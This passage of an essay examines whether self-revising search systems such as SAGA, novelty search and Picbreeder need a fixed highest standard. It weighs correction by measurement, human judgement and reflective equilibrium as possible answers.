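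Every row has an entry in the last column, as the argument predicts. The entry for novelty search also shows that a change can be useful even if nothing judges it. The novelty score changes automatically as the archive fills, and the search still does well. Lehman and Stanley also tried selecting robots at random, which solved the hard maze in four of 40 runs, one more than with the fitness function, so a bad standard can be worse than none. But they still had to identify the successful robots, which they did by checking whether a robot had finished within five units of the target.

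### Can the world correct a standard?

A critic could reply that the chain may end in facts rather than in another score. When the frozen proxy predicted bright proteins and the measurements showed dim ones, the proxy's error was clear without a higher evaluator. Laboratory tests exposed errors in SAGA's activity model in the same way. All 28 compounds had passed the computational checks, but 24 failed to block 80% of bacterial growth.

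This reply works for any standard that implies a prediction. SAGA's penalty of 0.15 for each primary amine implies a prediction about how fast the body breaks a molecule down, so a chemist could measure that rate and correct the penalty. A system with regular access to measurements could keep correcting such errors without a person writing a new formula.

A measurement can't show that metabolic stability matters, or how much antibacterial activity is worth giving up for it. Strain on a fusion reactor's coils can be measured, but it counted against the controller only because the physicists wanted to protect the machine. If one evaluator rewards activity and another rewards safety, and both measure accurately, no experiment can show which to use. Measurements can therefore end the regress when the question is whether a proxy is accurate, but when the question is which goal to pursue, they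 only provide evidence that something else has to weigh.

### People who change their minds

People often learn what they want by seeing results. In one of SAGA's co-pilot runs, a scientist looked at the top ten molecules, noticed that some would be hard to make, and asked for a score that measured this. Stanley's slides describe a picture of a skull that emerged on Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like. Searches that aimed directly at the skull did terribly even after 30,000 generations, because its ancestors looked nothing like skulls. Visitors had kept those ancestors because they found them interesting for other reasons. Woolley and Stanley added this kind of judgement to novelty search by letting a person pick out interesting behaviours.

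Each person's taste is a further standard, as a defender of the regress argument will answer. But the visitors to Picbreeder had not written their taste down, it may not have covered those pictures until they saw them, and it could change again afterwards. If the person counts as part of the system, a defender who gives this answer concedes that the system's highest standard isn't fixed.

The automated part of the system gains less, as Janus illustrates. When Liu and colleagues changed the weights on two wavelengths from equal to 0.8 and 0.2, they could adapt an existing proxy immediately, and it ranked 36 new candidates almost perfectly with no further real evaluations. But Janus had no way to come up with the new weights itself.

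On the antibiotic task, SAGA's three modes performed about equally well because they settled on similar objectives with or without scientists. Without a scientist revising the objectives, the language models could evidently still identify some of the problems a chemist would ordinarily object to. But their criteria for what counts as a problem come from training, and the search tests those criteria only when people or measurements challenge them.

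### Standards without a top

The most ambitious reply is that the chain of standards may be circular, with no standard above the others and each open to revision in light of the rest. The philosopher John Rawls described moral reasoning this way. People adjust their principles to fit their judgements about cases, adjust some of those judgements to fit the principles, and aim for a balance he called reflective equilibrium.

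SAGA does something similar on a small scale. In its autopilot run on nanobodies, the planner put more weight on avoiding sequences that cause trouble in manufacturing. Those sequences became rarer, but the designs had fewer hydrogen bonds and less contact area with their target. In the next round, the planner gave more weight to both.

But finding a conflict between standards doesn't determine how to resolve it. The negative correlation between activity and drug-likeness was equally compatible with demanding more drug-like molecules and with dropping drug-likeness as a goal. SAGA did the first because the charter requires both activity and drug-likeness. Without a charter, the outcome would depend on the starting weights and on the rule for changing them.

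Coevolution, in which candidates are scored against each other rather than by a fixed function, gives another reason for caution. Lehman and Stanley note that such searches have had impressive successes but often settle on mediocre solutions, cycle, or stall when one side gets too far ahead. Standards that score each other could fail in the same ways, and cycling may look like steady progress from within the system because each new standard beats the one before it.

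Human standards in science and ethics may well have no fixed standard above them, and people still regard some revisions as improvements. But they can only judge a revision by the standards they hold at the time, and someone who started with different standards might disagree. The regress argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that a self-revising search needs either a standard it never changes or a set of starting standards and a way to revise them. In the second case, the designers no longer choose the final target, but they still choose the starting standards and what can change the search's direction.
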